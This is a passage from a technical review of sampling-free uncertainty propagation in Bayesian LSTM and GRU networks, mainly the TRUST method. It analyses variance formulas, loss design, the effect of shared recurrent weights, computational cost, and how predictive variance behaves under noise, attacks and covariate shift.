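| Content kept, $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$ | Product | 0.881 | 0.0322 |
| Content added, $i_t\odot g_t$ | Product | 0.231 | 0.0172 |
| Cell $c_t$ | Sum | 1.112 | 0.0494 |
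| $\tanh(c_t)$ | Taylor | 0.805 | 0.0061 |
| Hidden state $s_t$ | Product | 0.588 | 0.0058 |

The standard deviation is 0.22 in the cell state but only 0.08 in the hidden state, because the flat part of the tanh shrinks the variation passed between them. The cell state retains its uncertainty, which can reach the hidden state at a later step.

Adding the variances of the kept and added content assumes that the two are uncorrelated. They usually are correlated, because all the gates take the same uncertain state as input. TRUST keeps this kind of covariance between two units of the same gate and sets it to zero between gates. In the GRU, Dera and colleagues do correct for one such correlation, which arises because the same update gate $z$ appears in both halves of the new state, $z\odot s_{t-1} + (1-z)\odot h$. With the cross-covariance, the gate contributes $\sigma_z^2(\mu_s-\mu_h)^2$ to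 a unit's variance (apart from small products of variances), instead of $\sigma_z^2(\mu_s^2+\mu_h^2)$. The corrected term is sensible because an uncertain choice between the old state and the candidate should not matter when the two agree.

None of the means in the table depends on a variance, so TRUST makes exactly the same prediction as an ordinary LSTM with every weight fixed at its mean. The same holds for the GRU. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) note this property in an earlier linearised method for large image networks. They compared that method with their own version, which uses exact means and variances for Gaussian inputs, so that the variance affects the prediction. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 87.2% accuracy with either the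 mean weights or the linearised method, and 88.1% with their version.

In the forward pass, the variance cannot filter the input features in a way that affects the prediction, although Dera and colleagues suggest that it acts as a filter on them. If TRUST stays more accurate than a standard network under noise or attack, it must be because training with its loss produced different mean weights.

### From class scores to probabilities

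For a forecast, the output layer is another inner product and the variance is ready to use. A classifier still has to turn its raw class scores $\tilde y$ into probabilities $p$ with the softmax function. This function mixes all the scores, so the slope becomes a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian:

$$\Sigma_{\hat y} \approx J\,\Sigma_{\tilde y}\,J^\top, \qquad J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top.$$

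With two classes this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}[p_1] \approx p_1^2(1-p_1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\tilde y_1-\tilde y_2].$$

If the difference between the scores has variance 1, the probability has variance 0.0625 at $p_1 = 0.5$ and 0.0001 at $p_1 = 0.99$. The variance of the score difference would have to be about 640 times as large at $p_1 = 0.99$ to give the same variance in the probability as at $p_1 = 0.5$. A classifier's predictive variance therefore depends on how extreme the predicted probability is as well as on how uncertain the weights are.

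### A loss that fits the variance to the errors

Dera and colleagues train the network by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i,t}\Big[\log|\Sigma_{\hat y}| + (y-\mu_{\hat y})^\top\Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1}(y-\mu_{\hat y})\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $N$ is the number of training sequences and $\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\Sigma_{\hat y}$ are the propagated moments. The bracket comes from a Gaussian likelihood whose covariance is the propagated one. For a single output with variance $v$ and residual $r = y-\mu$, the bracket is $\log v + r^2/v$, which is smallest at $v = r^2$. Over many inputs with the same $v$, the best value is the mean squared error. Training thus adjusts the weight variances until the propagated variance matches the size of the residuals.

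The usual Gaussian ELBO handles the variance quite differently. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, give the target a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of its own. In terms of the output's mean $m$ and variance $v$, their expected log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-m)^2 + v}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $v$ appears only as a penalty and shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a sensor has a noise variance of 0.04 and the network's mean forecast is perfect. With plenty of data, $v$ in this objective goes to zero and $\sigma^2$ to 0.04. In TRUST's loss, $v$ is the only variance, so it must settle near 0.04 however many sequences there are.

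TRUST's variance is therefore better understood as an estimate of total error, which the propagation formulas distribute over different inputs, than as purely epistemic uncertainty. In the forward pass it comes only from the weights, as epistemic variance should, but training scales it to cover sensor noise and model error as well. This may be just what a user wants for a warning that predictions are unreliable. It is less useful for deciding whether to collect more data, because much of the variance would remain afterward.

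Other propagation methods do separate the two kinds. Dahale, Munikoti and Natarajan (2023), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Neural SDE-RNN*, carry a covariance through a GRU by the same kind of linearisation, but their GRU has fixed weights and the covariance enters with noisy measurements:

$$P_t = (\Delta_h v)\,P_{t-1}\,(\Delta_h v)^\top + (\Delta_x v)\,\Sigma_t\,(\Delta_x v)^\top.$$

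Here $\Delta_h v$ and $\Delta_x v$ are the slopes of the GRU step with respect to the state and the input, and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the sensor noise. In this method, the GRU step adds aleatoric uncertainty, and a separate random process between observations adds epistemic uncertainty. The propagation formulas are similar for both, so one can interpret a propagated variance only by knowing where it entered the computation and which loss determined its size.

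TRUST's loss differs from the ELBO defined earlier because it takes the log-density of the averaged prediction instead of averaging the log-likelihood over the weights. The log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. Dera and colleagues also weight the KL term by a factor $\lambda$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, depending on the dataset. Because the fit term is an average over $N$ sequences, the KL factor in the ELBO would be $1/N$. A factor of $10^{-4}$ is right for 10,000 training sequences but too small for fewer, in which case the residuals affect the weight variances more and the prior affects them less.

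In classification, $J\Sigma_{\tilde y}J^\top$ has a determinant of zero, because the probabilities sum to one and raising all the class scores equally does not change them. The loss contains the inverse of this matrix and the logarithm of its determinant, which are both undefined. An implementation has to add a small constant to the diagonal, or do something equivalent, and this constant sets a minimum on the variance that the loss can fit.

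### Better rules for the curve

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling-free Uncertainty Estimation in Gated Recurrent Units with Exponential Families*, built a GRU that propagates moments four years before TRUST. Every weight has its own mean and variance, and their linear rule has the same three parts, though they keep only variances and drop all covariances between units. What differs is the activation function. The sigmoid closely resembles a rescaled probit, the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, and the average of a probit over a Gaussian input has a closed form. For an input with mean $m$ and variance $v$ this gives

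$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(b)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

The mean output now depends on the input variance. A gate with $m = 2$ has a mean output of 0.88 when its input is certain and 0.78 when the input has variance 4, whereas the Taylor rule gives 0.88 in both cases. To compute the output variance, Hwang and colleagues also need the mean of $\sigma(b)^2$, which they approximate with a second, shifted sigmoid. The formulas for tanh follow from $\tanh(b) = 2\sigma(2b)-1$.

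The next table compares the two rules with the true variance of $\tanh(b)$ for a Gaussian $b$, computed by numerical integration.

| Mean and variance of $b$ | True variance | Taylor rule | Probit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.051 |

The Taylor rule is excellent for small variances. For large ones it is too high in the middle of the curve and far too low on the flat part, where the tangent hardly rises but the distribution extends back into the steep region. The probit rule copes with the large variance in the middle but has a floor. The shifted sigmoid does not match $\sigma^2$ exactly, so the rule gives $\tanh(b)$ a variance of 0.05 at $m = 0$ even when $b$ is perfectly certain. In a recurrent network that spurious variance comes in again at every step. (Anyone implementing the method from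 the paper's table of operations should also check the line for the variance of the new state. It squares the gate's variance where the product rule has the gate's mean, and looks like a misprint.)

Both rules keep only two moments, which describe a distribution fully only if it is Gaussian. Thompson and colleagues keep the whole distribution as its characteristic function, $\phi_X(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions. With a fixed input and Gaussian weights, the sum entering each unit is exactly Gaussian. The activation is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, and its effect on the characteristic function also has a closed form. Multiplying the units' characteristic functions gives the characteristic function of the output, and an inverse Fourier transform turns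 that into a probability density, with no approximation at any step.

The exact method served as a check on methods that match a Gaussian to the mean and variance. One test used a small network trained on 30 points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle. Where there were training points, the Gaussian methods agreed with extensive sampling. Inside the gap they understated the uncertainty, and only the exact method agreed with sampling. The errors were much larger for motor-insurance claims, which have a heavy tail. For a high-risk driver, one Gaussian method understated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of $10^8$. So did sampling with 1,000 draws. Sampling needed $10^{11}$ draws to reach the exact answer.

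The method is exact for a single Bayesian layer with a fixed input and a fixed linear readout. A recurrent network stops meeting these conditions at its second step, when the input includes a random state that all the units share. The units' activations are then correlated, and Thompson and colleagues say the method's greatest limitation is that it cannot capture such correlations. The method could still be used for a Bayesian last layer on top of an LSTM with fixed weights, but this would ignore uncertainty in the recurrent weights.

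### The same weight at every step

The inner-product rule requires $w$ and $x$ to be independent. Dera and colleagues assume this at every step, but it is true only at the first. After that, $x$ contains a state that the same weights helped produce. For example, a high draw of a recurrent weight raises the previous state and then multiplies it.

The simplest case with an exact answer is a single linear unit without inputs, $s_t = w\,s_{t-1}$, with $s_0 = 1$ and $w$ drawn once from $N(0.9, 0.1^2)$. After two steps $s_2 = w^2$, whose variance is $4\mu^2\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^4 = 0.0326$. The independence rule takes $s_1$, with mean 0.9 and variance 0.01, and multiplies it by a fresh $w$:

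$$0.81\times 0.01 + 0.81\times 0.01 + 0.01\times 0.01 = 0.0163.$$

That is exactly half. The table continues the calculation.

| Steps | True variance | Independence rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0326 | 0.0163 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.0620 | 0.0199 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.0221 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.519 | 0.0159 | 33 |

For a small weight variance the ratio after $T$ steps is about $T$, so the standard deviation is too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{T}$. Let $a_t$ be the effect on the output of a small change in the weight at step $t$ alone. With one weight for the whole sequence, these effects add up before squaring. Under the independence rule they are squared first:

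$$\text{true: } \sigma^2\Big(\sum_t a_t\Big)^2, \qquad \text{independence rule: } \sigma^2\sum_t a_t^2.$$

The rule therefore gives the variance of a network that draws new weights at every time step, the model Fortunato and colleagues ruled out.

If the effects have opposite signs, the rule overestimates the variance instead. If the same unit receives an input of −1.8 at the first step, then $s_1 = w - 1.8$ and $s_2 = w^2 - 1.8w$. At $w = 0.9$ the two effects are 0.9 and −0.9 and cancel. The true variance of $s_2$ is 0.0002, but the rule still gives 0.0163, about 80 times the true value. Because the error depends on the input sequence, no single correction factor can remove it.

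These results are calculated for a scalar linear unit, not measured on TRUST. In a trained network, the tanh limits how far the state can grow, and with many units and a changing input, many of the effects may cancel. But the memory path of an LSTM is fairly close to the scalar case. As long as the forget gate stays near a constant value $f$, old cell content decays as $f^T$, and an error in the gate's weights recurs at every step. Training can also hide the problem, because TRUST's loss fits the propagated variance to the residuals. If the formula underestimates the variance, the weight variances can grow to compensate. The average variance on familiar data may then be about right, even though the weight distribution is not a good posterior and the variance may be wrong for sequences with a different pattern.

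Other work on recurrent networks supports the concern. *Lecture notes* (2026), a text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, treats the unrolled network as a deep network and shows that sharing one weight matrix creates correlations between time steps that an ordinary deep network does not have. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (2019) calculates how far signals travel through gated networks, assuming separate weights at each step. In its experiments with shared weights, training generally went better where signals were predicted to travel further, but the networks deviated from the prediction.

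A remedy exists. Look, Kandemir and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models*, propagate moments through networks that model how a hidden state changes over time, and they treat both cases. With weights drawn anew at each step, state and weights are uncorrelated and the simple rule applies. With one draw for the whole sequence, they also track the covariance $C$ between state and weights. For a single weight and state that are jointly Gaussian, the variance of the product becomes

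$$\mu_w^2\Sigma_s + \mu_s^2\Sigma_w + \Sigma_w\Sigma_s + 2\mu_w\mu_s C + C^2.$$

In the two-step example, $C = 0.01$, so the new terms add 0.0162 and 0.0001 to 0.0163 and give the correct 0.0326. The covariance between weights and hidden state is difficult to track because of its size. For an LSTM layer with 100 units and 52,000 weights, it has 5.2 million entries, and the network must update them at every step.

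Errors from the activation rule also accumulate. Wieczorek and colleagues found that approximation errors compound with depth, so they inserted scaling factors at key layers and fit them on held-out data. The depth of an unrolled recurrent network grows with the length of its sequence. It could use scaling factors too, but they would correct only the average error, not the part that depends on the input.

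### What it costs

For an LSTM layer with 30 inputs and 100 hidden units, Dera and colleagues count 52,000 parameters in the standard version, 52,800 in TRUST and 104,000 in Bayes by Backprop. The 800 extra parameters in TRUST are two variances for each unit in each of the four gates. TRUST has fewer parameters than Bayes by Backprop because it doesn't give every weight its own variance. Avoiding sampling doesn't require this restriction, since Hwang and colleagues propagate moments with a separate variance for every weight.

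The inference times, in seconds for a whole test set, are less uniform. Bayes by Backprop and variational dropout used 20 runs per input.

| Dataset | Units per layer | TRUST LSTM | Bayes by Backprop | Variational dropout | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 30 | 6.3 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 1.6 |
| Power consumption | 100 | 19.9 | 43.5 | 28.8 | 2.1 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 200 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
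| PeMS-SF (road traffic) | 400 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 1.7 |

TRUST is faster than the sampling methods on three datasets and slower on ECG5000, where it takes twice as long as Bayes by Backprop and seven times as long as variational dropout. The GRU versions show the same pattern, though the gap to Bayes by Backprop on ECG5000 is small (3.1 seconds versus 2.7). TRUST takes 4 to 14 times as long as a standard LSTM.

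The full covariance matrix is one likely reason. A gate with $H$ units needs about $H^2$ multiplications to process the previous state and about $2H^3$ to propagate that state's covariance matrix through the same weights. With 200 units, propagating the covariance takes about 400 times as much arithmetic as processing the state once, while drawing 20 samples takes 20 times as much. Running times rise less steeply because processors handle large matrix products efficiently. TRUST still beats sampling on PeMS-SF with 400 units, so layer width alone does not explain the ECG5000 result.

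Methods that keep only variances need less computation. The method of Wieczorek and colleagues takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass. Hwang and colleagues report about 3 seconds for each training epoch of 30 short video sequences, compared with about 40 seconds for a dropout LSTM with 50 draws. These methods ignore the covariances between units, which affect the output as soon as the next layer adds the units together. If two units each have variance 0.01 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum has variance 0.036, but a method that keeps only variances gives 0.02.

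## What the mathematics says about noise and uncertainty

The variance formulas explain how uncertainty can grow with input noise, as Dera and colleagues report for TRUST, but they also allow the opposite.

### Noise enlarges the input

At the first time step, the variance of a unit's inner product $b$ comes from the weights alone:

$$\mathrm{Var}[b] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of weight $i$. Independent noise of standard deviation $s$ on every input raises the average of each $x_i^2$ by $s^2$, so on average it adds $s^2\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ to the variance. Take 30 inputs whose squares sum to 10, and a variance of 0.01 for every weight. The clean variance is 0.100. Noise with $s = 0.5$ adds $0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$, which makes 0.175.

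When all the input weights of a unit have the same variance, as in TRUST, the average growth depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{\text{noisy variance}}{\text{clean variance}} = 1 + 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10}.$$

The variance rises by 1% at 20 dB, 10% at 10 dB and 100% at 0 dB. If a network's predictive variance rises much faster than this, the cause must be in later time steps or layers.

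The formula does not distinguish noise from signal. A louder clean signal whose squared values sum to 17.5 also gives a variance of 0.175, and failed sensors that return only zeros give no variance except that of the bias.

### Saturation can reverse the growth

TRUST then multiplies the variance by the squared slope of the tanh. If the mean of $b$ is 0.5, the slope is 0.786 and the clean variance of 0.100 becomes 0.062. If the noise moves the mean to 1.5, where the slope is only 0.181, the noisy variance of 0.175 becomes 0.0057, less than a tenth of the clean value. This linear approximation exaggerates the drop, but numerical integration still gives a fall from 0.059 to 0.011.

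This need not be rare. If the 30 mean weights each have a magnitude of 0.37, noise with $s = 0.5$ shifts the mean of $b$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. Under the tangent rule, the variance after the tanh then falls in about half of all cases. The average variance still rises, because the noise sometimes moves the unit to the steep middle of the curve. It rises by about 20%, from 0.062 to about 0.074, compared with 75% before the tanh.

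Bounded activations also limit how large the variance can get. The output of a tanh unit lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1, and the same limit holds for the hidden states of an LSTM or GRU. If a linear output layer takes 100 hidden units as input and each weight has a variance of 0.01, uncertainty about the weights adds at most $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ to the variance of the forecast. If the hidden values have a mean square of 0.3 on clean data, this contribution starts at 0.3, and even very strong noise can only slightly more than triple it. The variance of a class probability, which lies between 0 and 1, can't exceed 0.25. Sampled predictions always stay within these limits, but variances calculated with the tangent rule can exceed them.

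### Attacks and noise of equal energy

An FGSM attack of size $\epsilon$ on $n$ inputs has energy $n\epsilon^2$, which is also the average energy of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$. Both disturbances raise the first-layer variance by about the same amount, unless the attack's signs happen to match those of the inputs.

Random noise and an attack of the same size affect the mean very differently, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, either one raises the variance of $b$ in the example from 0.100 to 0.101. Random noise typically shifts the mean of $b$ by 0.10, whereas an attack aimed at this unit shifts it by $0.05 \times 30 \times 0.37 = 0.56$. An attack that pushes the unit from 0.5 up to 1.06 lowers the variance after the tanh from 0.062 to 0.015, while one that pushes it down to −0.06 raises the variance to 0.100. The variance can therefore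 give a weaker or stronger warning depending on the direction of the push, which cannot be inferred from the size of the input.

Giving each weight its own variance, as Bayes by Backprop does, helps little. Each term in the first-layer variance still depends on the input only through $x_i^2$, while an attack is strong because it coordinates the signs of many small changes. The variance could reflect that coordination only through covariances between weights, which both methods set to zero.

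### Unfamiliar inputs and undecided weights

Many researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to rise as inputs move away from the training data. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) gives a strong version of this view, in which an input's uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to its probability density. A threshold on the uncertainty would then pick out unfamiliar images. In *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) describe higher uncertainty away from the training data as part of the promise of Bayesian networks. Noise usually moves an input away from the training data, so on this view the variance should grow.

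*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) disputes the link between high predictive variance and unfamiliar inputs. A posterior over weights describes which weights could explain the data, which need not reflect where the training inputs were dense. The variance is high in unfamiliar regions if the prior allows a wide range of predictions everywhere and the data narrow that range only near the training points. Only some Bayesian models behave this way.

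Epistemic variance can be lower where there are no data than where the data lie. The model $y = wx$, which has a single weight, is an example. Suppose half of 100 training points have $x = -1$ and half have $x = 1$, the noise in the targets has variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is $N(0,1)$. The posterior variance of $w$ is then $1/101$, so the epistemic variance of the prediction is about $0.0099\,x^2$. This is zero at $x = 0$, where there are no data, and 0.0099 at $x = \pm 1$, where all the data lie.

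Poor uncertainty estimates may also have causes other than the approximations in variational inference. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact. With common architectures, the resulting uncertainty did not reflect the process that generated the data. They found results consistent with this in finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Neal used under its earlier name, hybrid Monte Carlo.

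The formulas for these recurrent networks support the sceptical view that variance under the weight posterior does not measure how unfamiliar an input is. The first-layer variance grows with the size of the input, and the tanh then rescales it by an amount that depends on each unit's pre-activation. Input size and pre-activation may both correlate with unfamiliarity in a particular dataset.

### Putting the noise into the model

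A model can represent input noise directly instead of relying on the weight posterior to reflect it. TRUST's inner-product formula already includes this noise through the input covariance $\Sigma_x$. In the example, setting $\Sigma_x = s^2 I$, again with $s = 0.5$, adds about 1.03 to the variance of $b$ through the mean weights and another 0.075 through the weight variances, raising it from 0.175 to about 1.28. Most of the noise reaches the unit through the mean weights and shifts the outputs of all weight draws together, so the disagreement between draws doesn't capture it.

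Errors-in-variables models, a standard tool in statistics, go a step further. They treat the reading $x'$ as a noisy measurement of an unknown true input $x$ and average over both unknowns:

$$p(y|x') = \iint p(y|x,w)\,p(x|x')\,q(w)\,dx\,dw.$$

Suppose the true inputs have mean zero and variance 1/3, and the noise variance is 0.25. If both are Gaussian, the best estimate of each true input is 57% of its reading, with a remaining variance of 0.143. A model that uses this estimate discounts noisy readings as well as widening its forecast, so it may also be more accurate. But it must be given the noise level $s$. If a sensor deteriorates and nobody updates $s$, the forecast variance will still reflect the sensor's former condition.

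A forecasting network can also supply its own input variance. In *Monitoring Time Series With Missing Values* (Barazani and Tolpin, 2022), each input consists of a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is zero for measured values. When a value is missing, the network's forecast from the previous step provides both numbers, so the uncertainty in that forecast feeds into the next one. The weights are ordinary fixed values. Training on one-step forecasts would not work because every input standard deviation would be zero, so Barazani and Tolpin trained the network on forecasts 2 to 16 steps ahead.

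The test data were network traffic and processor use from 100 cloud computers, with 5% to 50% of the values removed. With half the values missing and training on 16 steps, the loss per point was 0.16 higher when each gap was filled with the forecast mean than when the pairs were used, and 0.30 higher when it was filled with a random draw from the forecast. If these losses are in nats, the pairs gave the true values about 17% and 35% more probability. With 5% missing and training on two steps, the differences were only 0.001 and 0.04. In one plotted example, filling gaps with the mean made later forecasts overconfident, and too many observations fell outside the 95% intervals. The experiment did not test noisy readings, which would still enter with a standard deviation of zero.

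### Weights that the data leave undetermined

A Bayesian network can lose more accuracy under noise than a standard one even when its posterior is nearly exact. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that have no effect on the training data. (Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and use.)

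In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, the corner pixels are always zero. The weights on these pixels therefore never affect the likelihood, and if the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior equals their prior. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which penalizes large weights, instead sets them to zero, where the prior density is highest. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, they don't affect the MAP network's output, but each network drawn from the Bayesian posterior multiplies them by random weights and passes the result on.

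The argument extends to any fixed linear relation between inputs, such as two sensors that always give the same reading, and to a recurrent network with an input channel that is idle throughout training.

In a model that is linear in its weights, the effect would be welcome because the random contributions average to zero, leaving the mean prediction unchanged while increasing the variance. In a nonlinear network the mean changes too. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for activations such as the ReLU, and a simple calculation gives a similar result for tanh. Suppose 20 idle inputs, whose weights have prior variance 0.01, receive noise with standard deviation 3. They add $20 \times 0.01 \times 9 = 1.8$ to the variance of $b$. If the other inputs contribute a fixed 1 to $b$, the average output falls from 0.76 to just under 0.5. The output variance rises from zero to about 0.4, so it still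 warns of the noise.

Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods on corrupted digits, using a fully connected network. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Their Gaussian noise is severe, with a standard deviation of 3 on normalised pixels. The mean-field column is for variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, as in Bayes by Backprop.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
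|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

The more faithful posterior does far worse under Gaussian noise. A more direct test supports the explanation that the training data leave some directions undetermined. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the MAP network was very robust and the HMC network was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Small training sets should leave more directions undetermined, and HMC also did worse with these, reaching 53.4% accuracy against 66.4% for MAP after training on 50 digits. The gap disappeared with 1,000 digits.

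HMC's predicted probabilities were more robust than its accuracy. On corrupted photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, its calibration was better than MAP's on average, but much worse than that of deep ensembles (separately trained networks with averaged predictions) when the corruption was strong. Under the strongest impulse noise, its calibration was also worse than MAP's.

Mean-field posteriors avoid part of the problem because they cannot represent correlations between weights. Suppose two sensors gave identical readings throughout training, so that the data determine only the sum of their weights. With a prior variance of 0.01 per weight, the difference between the weights keeps its prior variance of 0.02 in the exact posterior. A mean-field posterior can make the sum precise only by making both weights precise. If each weight ends up with a variance of 0.0001, their difference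 has a variance of 0.0002. If noise then pushes one reading up by 1 and the other down by 1, the exact posterior adds 0.02 to the variance of $b$, while the mean-field posterior adds only 0.0002. The smaller increase makes the mean-field network steadier, but it also makes the variance a poor warning that the sensors disagree.

When a channel is always zero, however, a mean-field posterior can match the prior weight by weight, so it has the same weakness as HMC. Variational dropout stays close to MAP because its weight variance, $p(1-p)m^2$, vanishes for an idle weight with $m$ near zero. An idle channel that becomes active therefore neither disturbs the prediction nor raises the uncertainty.

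### Changing the prior, the input or the training noise

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer called EmpCov, with covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is here the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Directions in which the training inputs never vary get a prior variance of only $\varepsilon$, so their weights stay near zero. With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did little against fog or added brightness, which shift all the pixels in the same direction. For those, Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small.

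EmpCov also improved calibration on CIFAR-10, to about the level of deep ensembles. But in the example with two sensors, it would remove the variance that signals their disagreement, just as the mean-field posterior does. Whether that is right depends on how informative the low-variance input directions are. Wang and Aitchison note that Zellner's g-prior, an older prior for regression, instead makes weights larger where the inputs vary little. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, whose low-variance directions are probably uninformative, and that the g-prior suits informative features with very different scales. Sensor data may well be of the second kind, for example when a pressure channel barely changes until something breaks.

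Wang and Aitchison's own remedy, ShiftMatch, leaves the prior and the training unchanged. It takes a batch of corrupted test inputs and transforms them, at every layer, so that their mean and covariance match those of the training data. For a direction with training variance $\lambda$ and added noise of variance $s^2$, the transformation multiplies the deviation from the mean by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s^2}}.$$

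With $s^2 = 0.25$, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 89% of its amplitude and a direction with $\lambda = 0$ keeps none. At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, ShiftMatch improved the accuracy of HMC by 24.6% and of deep ensembles by 12.4%, which made the two about equal. However, ShiftMatch needs many inputs with similar corruption before it can correct any of them, and a monitor for a single patient may not collect enough in time.

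The same HMC samples also worked well for detecting unfamiliar images, even without ShiftMatch. In Wang and Aitchison's test on photographs of house numbers, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with these samples was less confident about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one 87% of the time, compared with 79% for deep ensembles. A posterior can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it predicts poorly on corrupted ones.

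In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) suggest why randomness during training might make a network more robust. Their networks have fixed weights and multiply each hidden unit by a random number; dropout is one example of this approach. Each random draw changes the output much as some corruption of the input would, so training with these draws makes the network more robust to those corruptions. Ordinary variational training fits the amount of randomness to the variability of the training data, which may be too little for a corrupted test set. Trinh and colleagues therefore add an entropy term that rewards a wider distribution of the random multipliers. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network whose multipliers started with standard deviations of about 0.16 with one that started at 0.32. The second gave the correct labels higher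 probability on clean images and at every level of corruption. The same mechanism could make the mean weights of a Bayesian recurrent network more robust, independently of its predictive variance.

### Wide networks can ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limitation. It applies to fully connected feedforward networks with a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function, one for which $\phi(-b) = -\phi(b)$, such as tanh. As the number of hidden units per layer grows, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior, as if there had been no training data. The predictions of the exact posterior do not converge to those of the prior. A more general version of the result covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant.

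The proof for the mean prediction starts from the fact that the prior itself is always a permitted choice of $q$, at a KL cost of zero. The optimal $q$ therefore pays a KL cost only up to the improvement in fit that it buys, and this has a limit that does not depend on the width. Since the KL term includes half the sum of the squared weight means, the means have a fixed budget as well. The random parts of the weights are symmetric around zero, and an odd activation keeps them so, which leaves the weight means as the only source of a non-zero average output. With one hidden layer of $M$ units, $D$ inputs and no output bias, the mean prediction satisfies

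$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]| \le \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}.$$

For a KL of 100 nats and inputs of average squared size 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only at about 890,000 units. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for ordinary networks. In their experiments, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two training targets, −1 and +1, the mean prediction of networks with more than 1,000 units was within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. On real and synthetic datasets, the error of tanh networks grew with width.

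The predictive variance of a network that has reverted to its prior still changes when noise is added to the inputs. For a very wide tanh network with one hidden layer and Coker and colleagues' standard Gaussian prior, the 30 inputs from the first example give a variance of 0.45 when clean and 0.48 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The variance grows even though the network has learned nothing, so growth alone is weak evidence that a network can distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

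It is not known how far this applies to recurrent networks. The theorem does not cover gates that multiply each other or weights that are reused at every step. More data also work against the effect, because the KL budget can grow in proportion to the number of observations. With one hidden layer, the guarantee requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of observations, whereas the recurrent layers that Dera and colleagues tested have at most a few hundred units. Coker and colleagues suggest that reducing the weight of the KL term, as TRUST does on small datasets, may counteract the excessive pull towards the prior in Bayesian networks generally. Changing the activation function may not prevent this pull. They construct a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not revert to the prior, but on the other datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks also tended to fit the data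 less well.

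## Experiments with random noise and unfamiliar inputs

Variance can grow under noise simply because the inputs get larger, so experiments have to test whether the growth is useful. Dera and colleagues measured accuracy and predictive variance on the same networks under the same noise.

### How the TRUST experiments worked

Dera and colleagues trained 34 networks. For 32 of them, they trained an LSTM and a GRU with each of four methods (TRUST, Bayes by Backprop, variational dropout and standard training) on each of four datasets. The other two were versions of DeepAR, a forecasting LSTM with fixed weights whose output layer returns a mean and a standard deviation. The tasks were forecasting the next value in two datasets, weather records and power consumption, and classifying examples in the other two, heartbeats (ECG5000) and road traffic (PeMS-SF).

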